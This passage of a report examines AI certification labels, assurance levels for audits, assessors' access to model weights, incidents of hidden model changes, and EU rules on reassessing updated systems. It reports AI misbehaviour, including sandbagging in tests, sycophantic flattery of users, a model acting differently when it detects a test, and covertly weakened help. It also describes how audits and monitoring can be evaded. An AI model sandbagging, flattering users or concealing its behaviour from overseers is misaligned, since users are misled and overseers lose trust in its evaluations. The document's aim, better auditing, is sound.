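The scheme gained several backers in 2026. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of cloud providers' security controls, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in their entries. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, partnered with AIUC on a certification for the business risks of AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). New certificate holders include BlackLine, which makes accounting software (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

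Some announcements make a certificate sound broader than it is. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, describes the company as "AIUC-1 certified", but the scheme examines individual agents, which the applicant chooses. A company with ten agents could submit only its most cautious one and, if it passed, describe itself the same way.

UL, the American product-testing company, awards physical products a UL AI Mark, which is closer to an ordinary safety mark. The mark is based on UL 3115, a set of criteria for products that contain AI, covering areas such as robustness and data handling. Assessors can apply these criteria alongside the usual safety standards, so a kettle containing an AI system would still need its electrical tests.

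### Public schemes in Germany and Singapore

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud AI services. An independent auditor examines the service against criteria such as robustness, performance, data quality and bias, then writes a report that the provider can share with customers. One kind of report covers whether suitable controls existed on a given date, and another covers whether they worked throughout a past period, usually several months.

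A report covering a period suits a changing service better than a test on one day, because the auditor can check how the provider handled updates during that period. But a report covering January to June is not evidence about a model the provider launched in July.

Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, gives companies a testing framework and software for examining their own systems. The company runs technical tests for properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its processes, and produces a report. The report can be informative, but it relies on the company's own tests and answers. AI Verify has no pass mark and leads to no certificate, so there is nothing to expire or withdraw when the system changes. In 2025, Singapore also piloted outside testing by pairing companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms.

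Both schemes produce reports for readers with some expertise, whereas Switzerland's Digital Trust Label, from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative, is a seal for the general public. Outside auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee of audit experts then double-checks the result (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*). The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

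### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors can check the same system against the same requirements using very different evidence. One might see only the system's answers, while the other sees its logs and interviews the staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference in audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that sell or carry out AI assessments, including AIUC and UL, and so have an interest in more auditing, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

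| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration and rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already; auditors have run pilots |
| 2, moderate | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff across several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
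| 3, high | The internals of all models; training data; records of computing use; decisions as the company makes them | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper calls its cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume significant investment begins soon. Level 2 also needed work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods.

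At level 1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and tries to break the safeguards. The auditor can then report that it found no glaring problems, but it takes most of the company's statements on trust. A level 1 audit can reveal that a model writes working attack code when an ordinary test asks for it. It is likely to miss a skill that only an expert could draw out, a gap between the company's documents and its practice, or anything the company is hiding.

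A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For instance, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to check whether the company ran them as described, and looks for sandbagging, where a model underperforms in tests to seem less capable. Level 2 is also the lowest level at which the auditor checks that customers are getting the model being examined, so level 1 conclusions provide evidence about quality but almost none about identity. A level 2 audit can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

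The upper levels progressively remove those assumptions. At level 3, auditors monitor the company for years and can examine anything, which should reveal most concealment but would not reveal a sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring itself. Level 4 is meant to work even when a well-funded company is determined to cheat, and the paper compares it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

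An audit's level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. A buyer may take "level 3" to mean a safer product than "level 1", but a level 3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Most firms that sell customer-service software cannot afford these audits. A smaller assessment can still use the idea behind the levels, at no extra cost, by stating on the label what the assessor was allowed to see.

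### How people read AI labels

Researchers have run several experiments on how labels affect people's opinions of AI systems. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-matched sample of 302. They used the Swiss Digital Trust Label and six hypothetical uses of AI, three with low stakes (choosing music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three with high stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval). The label significantly raised trust and willingness to use the AI at both levels of stakes, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high.

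Interviewees said that a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection but would do less to ease worries about how well the AI performed. They strongly preferred independent audits, and noted that a criterion such as "fairness" can mean different things to different people.

The study is limited by its hypothetical scenarios and by its use of each participant as their own comparison, which may have drawn attention to the label. Even so, it is worrying that participants were more willing to let a labelled AI take part in a medical diagnosis, where accuracy is what a patient most needs. The label's 35 criteria fall into four categories, none of which is accuracy, and the paper's example under "reliability" is keeping the service running.

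*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, but people's trust in the AI did increase if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, since an unfamiliar seal gives people little reason to change their minds. Participants understood verification seals least but wanted verification most, so demand for a label is weak evidence that people know what it means.

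Other research is similarly mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that one research group found that labels did not increase trust in online shops, but years later found them highly effective. Familiarity is a plausible explanation. If so, AI labels could become more persuasive even if the audits behind them don't improve. The paper also describes a "tipping point" theory, under which labels work best for systems that already seem moderately trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) instead describes the theory as predicting that labels raise trust only in systems below some threshold of trustworthiness. If that version is right, labels most influence people's opinions of the weakest products.

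A label's wording can also affect how people see a product. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an online study in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then judged three scenarios and filled in a questionnaire. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change how people judged the scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Assessors do not test cars for benevolence, so it is better for a label to name the requirement that the product met.

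The most serious effect of certification may be on how carefully people check the AI's work. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but both effects faded once they had used the system.

That is reassuring for tools whose mistakes are easy to see. But a courier's customer may ask a chatbot about refunds only once a year, and may never find out if it wrongly says that no refund is due, so the customer has little experience to correct the first impression.

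In one set of experiments, seeing labelled AI systems made people trust unlabelled ones less. This lower trust is fair if the unlabelled system failed an assessment, but its provider may only have decided not to pay for one.

### A label for a customer-service assistant

Suppose a software company sells a parcel courier a hosted assistant that answers questions about deliveries and can refund up to €50 without human approval. The assistant runs on a language model that another company hosts. The label below is for this imaginary product.

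| Field | Entry on the label | False impression it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Parcel assistant 4.2, web chat, English only | That the label covers the company's other assistants, other languages or version 5 |
| Configuration | Language model dated 3 September 2026; system prompt 118; refund limit €50. Assessor holds hashes of the prompt and settings | That every product built on the same model behaves the same way |
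| Requirement and result | Wrong answers on delivery and refund rules: 41 in 3,000 (limit 2%). Improper refunds: 0 in 1,000 attempts to trick the assistant. Leaks of customer data: not tested | That the assistant is "safe" in every respect |
| Test date | 5–16 October 2026 | That someone is testing it today |
| Assessor | Name of an independent laboratory, its accreditation for software testing, and who paid | That a public authority approved the product, or that the laboratory worked for free |
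| Access obtained | Live service, system prompt, settings and logs. Weights not seen; model version as stated by its host | That an expert has looked inside the model |
| Permitted changes | Daily updates to help pages on delivery times; page layout | That nothing has changed since the test, or that the company may change anything |
| Expiry | 16 January 2027, or earlier if anything else changes | That one pass lasts for the life of the product |
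| Live status | Link to the assessor's own page, showing whether the certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn, and the date of the last check | That a logo on the seller's website proves a certificate is in force |

The entry on wrong answers needs the number of test conversations as well as the percentage, because the percentage alone doesn't show how much the result could be due to chance. With 41 errors in 3,000 conversations, the observed rate is about 1.4%, and the upper end of the usual 95% margin is just under 1.9%, still within the limit. With 4 errors in 300, the observed rate would have been almost the same, but the margin would have reached about 3.4%, and the laboratory could not have ruled out a true rate above the limit.

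The clean result on refunds is easier to overinterpret. By the same reasoning, no failures in 1,000 attempts means that tricks like the ones the laboratory tried are unlikely to succeed more than about 0.3% of the time. The result doesn't cover the new tricks that fraudsters look for, and one that works can be repeated thousands of times before anyone notices. The statistics for ordinary enquiries are more dependable if the laboratory drew its test conversations from the real mix of questions customers ask.

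The label includes a line on data leaks because buyers would otherwise assume that the laboratory had tested for them. Germany's GS mark excludes bicycle locks for a similar reason. Fin's list of common risks for customer-service agents also includes harmful outputs and failures to pass a customer on to a human, so a real label would need to show a result or "not tested" for each of those too.

The weakest entry is the version of the language model. The software company doesn't hold the weights, and the laboratory saw only the responses sent over the network, so both depend on the host's statement. The host might quantise the model in November to save money, without changing its name or date. This would end the certificate under the label's terms, but people outside the host might not know about the change. The label can at least disclose that this entry depends on the host's statement, so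 that a buyer with more at stake than €50 refunds can ask for better evidence.

The status page has the same weakness, because it can only reflect what the assessor knows. It does prevent the software company from displaying a mark after the assessor has withdrawn it, since customers can check on the assessor's site. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the assessor keeps an up-to-date record of the conditions that the certificate depends on, and flags or downgrades the certificate when a material change occurs. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on which changes to an AI system are material. The draft label avoids this problem by listing the permitted changes and treating all others as material, which may be too strict for a company that adjusts its system prompt every week.

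### A pass mark, a grade or the full details

Most of the courier's customers just want to find a parcel, so they will read a short mark at most, not nine fields. A pass mark is also easy to enforce, since the assistant either has a valid certificate or it doesn't. But an assistant with 1.9% wrong answers would carry the same mark as one with 0.1%, a difference of about 3,600 wrong answers a month at 200,000 conversations. Once a company has passed, further improvement also wouldn't change its label.

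Letter grades would reward that improvement. The German engineering association VDE published a specification in 2022 that rates an AI system separately on values such as transparency, privacy and reliability, much like the EU's energy label for fridges. It sets no minimum, so a badly graded product can still have a label. Keeping the values separate is sensible, because a good grade for privacy does not make up for wrong answers. But energy grades work because every fridge in a category goes through the same test. Customer-service assistants answer different questions for different businesses, so a B for a courier's assistant would be hard to compare with a B for a bank's. Grades also imply more precision than a hosted model can support, since an update could move the product up or down a grade overnight.

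A detailed label is the most accurate of the three, and it gives a company's purchasing team something to check. But people may be impressed by the detail without using it. In the experiments on unlabelled systems, labels that displayed the principles of trustworthy AI made the AI seem more trustworthy than a simple label did, although a list of principles is hardly evidence that the system follows them. Adding fields could likewise increase trust among readers who don't look closely at the entries.

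The best label for the parcel assistant is probably a short mark that names the requirement and the date, such as "Delivery and refund answers: passed, October 2026", with a link to the full table on the assessor's site. Customers can see from the mark roughly what the laboratory tested, and it avoids the word "trustworthy". The courier's purchasing team can follow the link, see that nobody tested for data leaks, and ask for that test before signing the contract.

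## Why assessors cannot see the weights or the updates

The language model's version was the weakest entry on the parcel assistant's label, because the laboratory could not verify what the host reported. The host doesn't give outsiders the weights or a full record of the changes it makes to the system around them. It has good reasons for keeping the weights secret. Updates stay hidden for more varied reasons, and in several well-documented cases the company running the model didn't know about the change either.

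### Why developers keep weights secret

Training a leading model is very expensive, and anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without repeating that work. Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential, so a developer that hands out copies risks losing legal protection as well as control of the weights. Competitors can learn something even from a model's answers by training their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters intended to detect distillation attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

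Theft is a bigger worry for the strongest models, because a thief gets the model without the safeguards the developer runs around it. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not recall the copy.

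These are strong arguments against giving assessors a copy of the weights, but weaker ones against letting them work with the weights on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the penetration testers they hire to look for security holes. For AI audits, they suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though someone would then have to check that system.

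The weights may also be stored abroad, and a national authority's power to enter a building normally ends at the border. Anthropic Ireland, for example, is the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, but that doesn't mean the weights are stored in Ireland. Even inside the right data centre, an inspector would find no single machine to examine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes models spread across tens of chips or more, on three families of hardware, with customers reaching them through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Anthropic's own API.

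A government could try to solve this by requiring companies to host their models locally, but a trade agreement may prohibit that. Under Article 19.12 of the USMCA, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, none of the three countries may require a business that Chapter 19 covers to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for operating there.

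### Do trade rules on source code protect weights?

The same chapter protects source code, the instructions that programmers write. Article 19.16 bars a government from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. For example, Canada could not make every American chatbot company hand over its source code before launch.

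The chapter doesn't mention weights. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Weights are the numbers those steps use, and they are separate from the steps, as a table of tax rates is separate from the instructions for calculating tax. They come from training, and developers usually store them in a separate file, so they are hard to describe as "expressed in" source code. A developer could reply that the steps are useless without the weights, and that the clause exists to stop governments from forcing companies to give up valuable software secrets.

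The wording suggests that the clause doesn't cover weights, but the point isn't settled. ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter or interpretation on source code and model weights as one possible result of the agreement's current review in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. It found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government text.

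Even if the clause does not cover weights, it covers much of what an assessor would want to see. The software that runs the model is source code, and so is the program that assembles the system prompt before each request.

An exception in the article lets regulators and courts require a company to make source code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The American consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that this allows disclosure only once a specific investigation has begun, which may be after the harm is done. It adds that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without seeing the code first. This reading is probably too narrow, because the text also lists inspections and examinations, and a regulator could reasonably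 call a review of one named product an examination. But if it examined every product on the market, "specific" would mean very little.

Public Citizen's objection that the article limits independent audits is stronger. The exception covers making code available to "the regulatory body", but most assessors are private firms. A law requiring companies to show their source code to a private certifier before selling their software would be hard to justify under the exception, unless the certifier was acting for the regulator.

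The article restricts only what governments can demand, so a company seeking a voluntary label can still show its code and weights to any assessor it chooses. The EU is not a party to the agreement, and the AI Act gives EU notified bodies a limited right to examine trained models.

### From black-box queries to full access

Black-box access, which every customer has, lets a tester only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind an answer, usually log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If the parcel assistant always picks its most likely word, a black-box tester sees the same "no" to a refund request whether the model gave that word a probability of 55% or 99%. A grey-box tester can see how close the model was to saying yes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues,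 2026) reports that only a fraction of public APIs supply these numbers.

White-box access lets the assessor examine the weights and intermediate calculations, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. The fullest access also includes the training data, internal test results, records of decisions and the staff. A useful compromise between grey-box and white-box access lets the assessor run its own analyses on the developer's computers and take away the results, but not a copy of the weights.

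An ordinary customer account can be misleading even for black-box work, because the provider's filters also apply to assessors. When Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. An assessor who tried to measure Fable 5's hacking skills through an ordinary account would largely be measuring Opus 4.8.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for deeper access, at a time when outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. It argues partly that deeper access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. To test whether a model can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions, a black-box tester has to guess at wordings, while a white-box tester can calculate how each small change to the input would change the probability of the forbidden answer,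 and use those calculations to search for a wording that works. The white-box tester can also fine-tune the model to find out whether a skill it seems to lack is only suppressed. The paper responds to the objection that such access invites leaks by proposing technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as remote analysis, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements.

Later evidence supports the paper's position on quality. Anthropic analysed the internal workings of Mythos 5 and found signs that the model represents some reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A tester who saw only the outputs would have had trouble establishing that. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 was treating a task as a test even when its written reasoning didn't mention one.

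Practice has changed less than the argument might suggest. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which Casper co-authored, still describes its lowest assurance level, based mostly on API access, as the peak of current practice.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that companies with complete access to their own models have missed serious faults that users with only black-box access then helped to expose. An assessor with the weights still has to think of the right test, and millions of users try things that no assessor would. Black-box access may also sometimes be enough to tell whether a model has changed since it was assessed, because Chauvin and colleagues can detect many changes from output text alone.

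### What the weights would not show

An assessor who received the whole file would have billions of unlabeled numbers. Each number contributes to a huge variety of answers, and its effect depends on the others, so no single number holds the parcel assistant's refund rule. A computer can use the weights to calculate the model's response to one input, but nobody knows how to work out from them how the model will respond to every input.

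Assessors also cannot try every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. White-box methods help an assessor choose which inputs to try, but finding no hidden fault doesn't prove that there is none.

Developers can't tell what a model does from its weights alone either. Anthropic holds the weights of Fable 5 and had to run the long series of tests in its system card to find out how the model behaves. Some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were faulty, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai. An assessor who read only the weights would not see that fix. A business that uses the model through the API normally writes its own system prompt,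 so it can't assume that it has the fix.

### Which parts can change

The table shows which parts of the parcel assistant can change and whether each change would alter a hash of the weights file.

| Part | Example of a change | Would the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The host trains the model further on customer feedback | Yes |
| Precision | The host switches to a 4-bit copy to save memory | Yes, if the hash is of the copy in use; no, if the software only rounds differently while running |
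| System prompt | A new line tells the assistant to keep its answers short | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to an older or cheaper model | No, because each model's file stays the same |
| Filters | The host blocks more questions about computer security | No |
| Tools | The assistant gains the power to change delivery addresses | No |
| Retrieved documents | The courier rewrites the refund policy that the assistant looks up | No |
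| Serving software | The host installs a new compiler or moves to different chips | No |
| Settings | The host shortens the time the model spends reasoning | No |

An assessor could also record hashes of the prompt, the filters and the software, as the laboratory did for the parcel assistant's prompt and settings. That catches more changes, but some of these files may change every day for harmless reasons. It also doesn't help much with routing, because hashes of two approved models don't show which one answered a particular customer.

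In the parcel example, two companies control these parts. The software company writes the system prompt and chooses the tools, while the host controls the weights, the precision and the serving software. Either company can make a change the other doesn't notice, so the assessor needs to hear about changes from both.

### Incidents at three companies in 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT‑4o used in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new training signal based on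 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT‑4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and then an earlier version again.

A label issued in March under the name GPT‑4o would have stayed on the product throughout. A hash of the weights on the label would no longer have matched after the update, but only OpenAI could have checked it. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, so an assessor would have had no particular reason to retest that weekend.

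Retesting might not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. An outside laboratory using the same kinds of test would probably have passed the new version too. The failure concerned the quality question at least as much as the identity question.

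The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the instructions given to the model. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as business software. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

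A label issued in April could have listed Grok's model and a hash of its weights, and both could still have been accurate while Grok was posting about South Africa. If the label had also included a hash of the prompt, anyone able to compute that hash on the live system could have detected the change. A duty to report changes would not have helped much, since whoever bypassed xAI's internal review was unlikely to notify an outside assessor.

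After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. On 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

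xAI called the fault behind Grok's antisemitic posts "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). If that is right, a June label with a hash of the weights would again have looked valid. An assessor who also compared the published prompts could have missed the problem, because the running code may add text that the published prompt doesn't include. One test a week at a random time would have had only about a one in ten chance of falling within the 16 hours that the fault lasted. Even with full access to the model, xAI had to experiment with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the behaviour.

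Anthropic's incident in August and September 2025 was accidental and much harder to notice. From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, which involved a compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip), sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

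Chauvin and colleagues correctly cite this as a case that went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests at its peak, but the share was far lower for most of that time. When it was 0.8%, an assessor who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance of never reaching a faulty server. But the requests weren't independent, because a user sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One tester could therefore spend a whole session on healthy servers while another reached almost only faulty ones.

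A label issued for Sonnet 4 in July would have named the right model, and the hash of its weights would have matched throughout. But the label's test results would have stayed more accurate on some services than on others. On Google's cloud, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an assessor who retested there would almost certainly have confirmed the original results. A label for a hosted model should therefore name the service through which the assessor reached it.

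Anthropic couldn't have reported these faults to an assessor in early August because it didn't know about them. Its evaluations missed the deterioration, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. User complaints eventually led to an investigation, and Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September. It denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't easily check that, but the technical detail it published makes an accident the most plausible explanation.

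### Further cases in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse for some users in March and April 2026 while the API underneath it was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. It told users about the change in the product, and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
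- On 26 March, an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, began deleting it at every turn. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

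These changes would have made a February label for Claude Code out of date on 4 March, although the model had the same name and weights, but would not have affected the accuracy of a February label for the API. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. The deletion fault passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A label that covers "the model" is little help to a company choosing a programming assistant, because all three problems arose in the product built around it.

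Anthropic chose to hide a change in Fable 5's behaviour from the people it affected. When released on 9 June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with developing leading AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic told users when its cybersecurity and biology filters switched them to a less powerful model, but not when it weakened this help. It had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, where researchers and developers soon found it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its rules against using Claude to build competing models.

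According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), the methods could include changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that shift the model's internal calculations, or fine-tuning a small number of extra weights. All three can leave the main weights file untouched, so its hash would stay the same even though the model behaved differently.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An assessor who sampled 3,000 ordinary requests at random would have had about a 41% chance of drawing none that were affected. An affected request would only have produced a poorer answer, which is easy to mistake for the best the model can do. An assessor who had read the system card could have tested AI development tasks directly, but would have needed a version of the model without the limits to measure how much less helpful they made it.

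A label issued in May would have covered an earlier model, so the fairest comparison is with one issued on release day. That label could have described the model's general coding ability accurately but misled an AI researcher about how much help to expect. It would also have needed correcting within two days. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and by 11 June it had replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an Opus model.

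## When an update needs a new assessment

Some updates make a label inaccurate within hours, while others, such as a new compiler that works as intended, affect nobody. Requiring a full reassessment after every change would make it impractical to fix security faults in a hosted model, but ignoring changes would soon leave the label describing a product that is no longer sold. A certification scheme therefore needs a rule for telling minor changes from major ones, and someone to apply it. The EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UN's rules on vehicle software each do this differently.

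### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Under Article 43(4), in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system modified this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if its existing customer keeps using it.

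Recital 128 of the Act sets a lower threshold for substantial modification. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Read literally, that could include routine server maintenance. But the definition in the article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so a provider that planned for operating-system upgrades and tests them has a good argument that they are not substantial.

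Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch. A tool that ranks job applicants might adjust its rankings every night based on which candidates recruiters chose to interview. These adjustments do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the recital, the conformity assessment must also have covered them.

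Most hosted language models do not learn in this sense, because their weights stay the same until the developer replaces them. Their providers may not need the exception, since the definition already excludes changes that the provider planned. How specific the plan has to be therefore matters a lot. The sentence "we may replace the language model" would cover almost any change to the product's behaviour. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical means for keeping the system compliant, but it does not specify which tests a new version must pass. A plan that sets no tests and no limits on changes is hard to accept as part of an assessment, because the assessor has nothing to check.

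Under internal control, the provider of a hiring tool decides whether its own update is substantial, but if a notified body has issued a certificate, that body decides. If a provider wrongly treats a major change as minor, its system is on the market without a valid assessment. A market surveillance authority has to find out about the change before it can act. It can then order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

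### Where the line is hard to draw

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers several difficult cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a high threshold for reassessment, supported or contributed to the series it belongs to. In one case, a retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment did not provide for these changes, they are probably substantial.

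The smaller variations are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the same tool to fill all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift how the tool treats different demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides, without any change to code or training data.
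- The vendor replaces the language model underneath with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

In each case, whether an update needs a new assessment depends partly on which changes the provider anticipated in the first one. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment's scope. A broad scope avoids later reassessments, but a provider that takes that scope seriously must do more testing at the start.

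An update to one product can also cause problems in another that has not changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert the ward about a patient. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alert system now receives scores on a different scale from the one its maker tested, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

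Providers also test new versions on randomly chosen users before releasing them, a practice called A/B testing. CERRE considers it unclear whether this counts as research or as putting a modified system into service. For a hiring tool, the second view is more convincing when the new version's rankings decide who gets an interview, because applicants are affected just as much as they would be outside an experiment.

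CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. It suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of the combined effect of small updates, so that they do not add up to a large unexamined one, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. The burden seems worth accepting for hosted models, because a provider can make dozens of small changes a year and honestly judge each one minor. A full repeat of the assessment may not be necessary, since the EU's general product guidance lets a manufacturer reassessing a modified product reuse tests of the parts that the change does not affect.

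In its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to publish guidelines on substantial modification in 2026. It does not appear to have published them by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists a draft template for fundamental-rights assessments among that month's developments, but no guidelines on modifications. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission says only that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate how their systems will evolve, and that substantial modifications may require a new assessment.

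The European Commission has explained the same term as it is used in the Cyber Resilience Act, a related law on the security of digital products. Its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026, announces non-binding guidance with 67 examples. According to CERRE, the test in the draft guidance was whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known risks more likely or more serious. AI guidelines could use the same method but would need their own examples, since a hiring tool can become less fair without becoming less secure.

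### Approving changes in advance: the FDA

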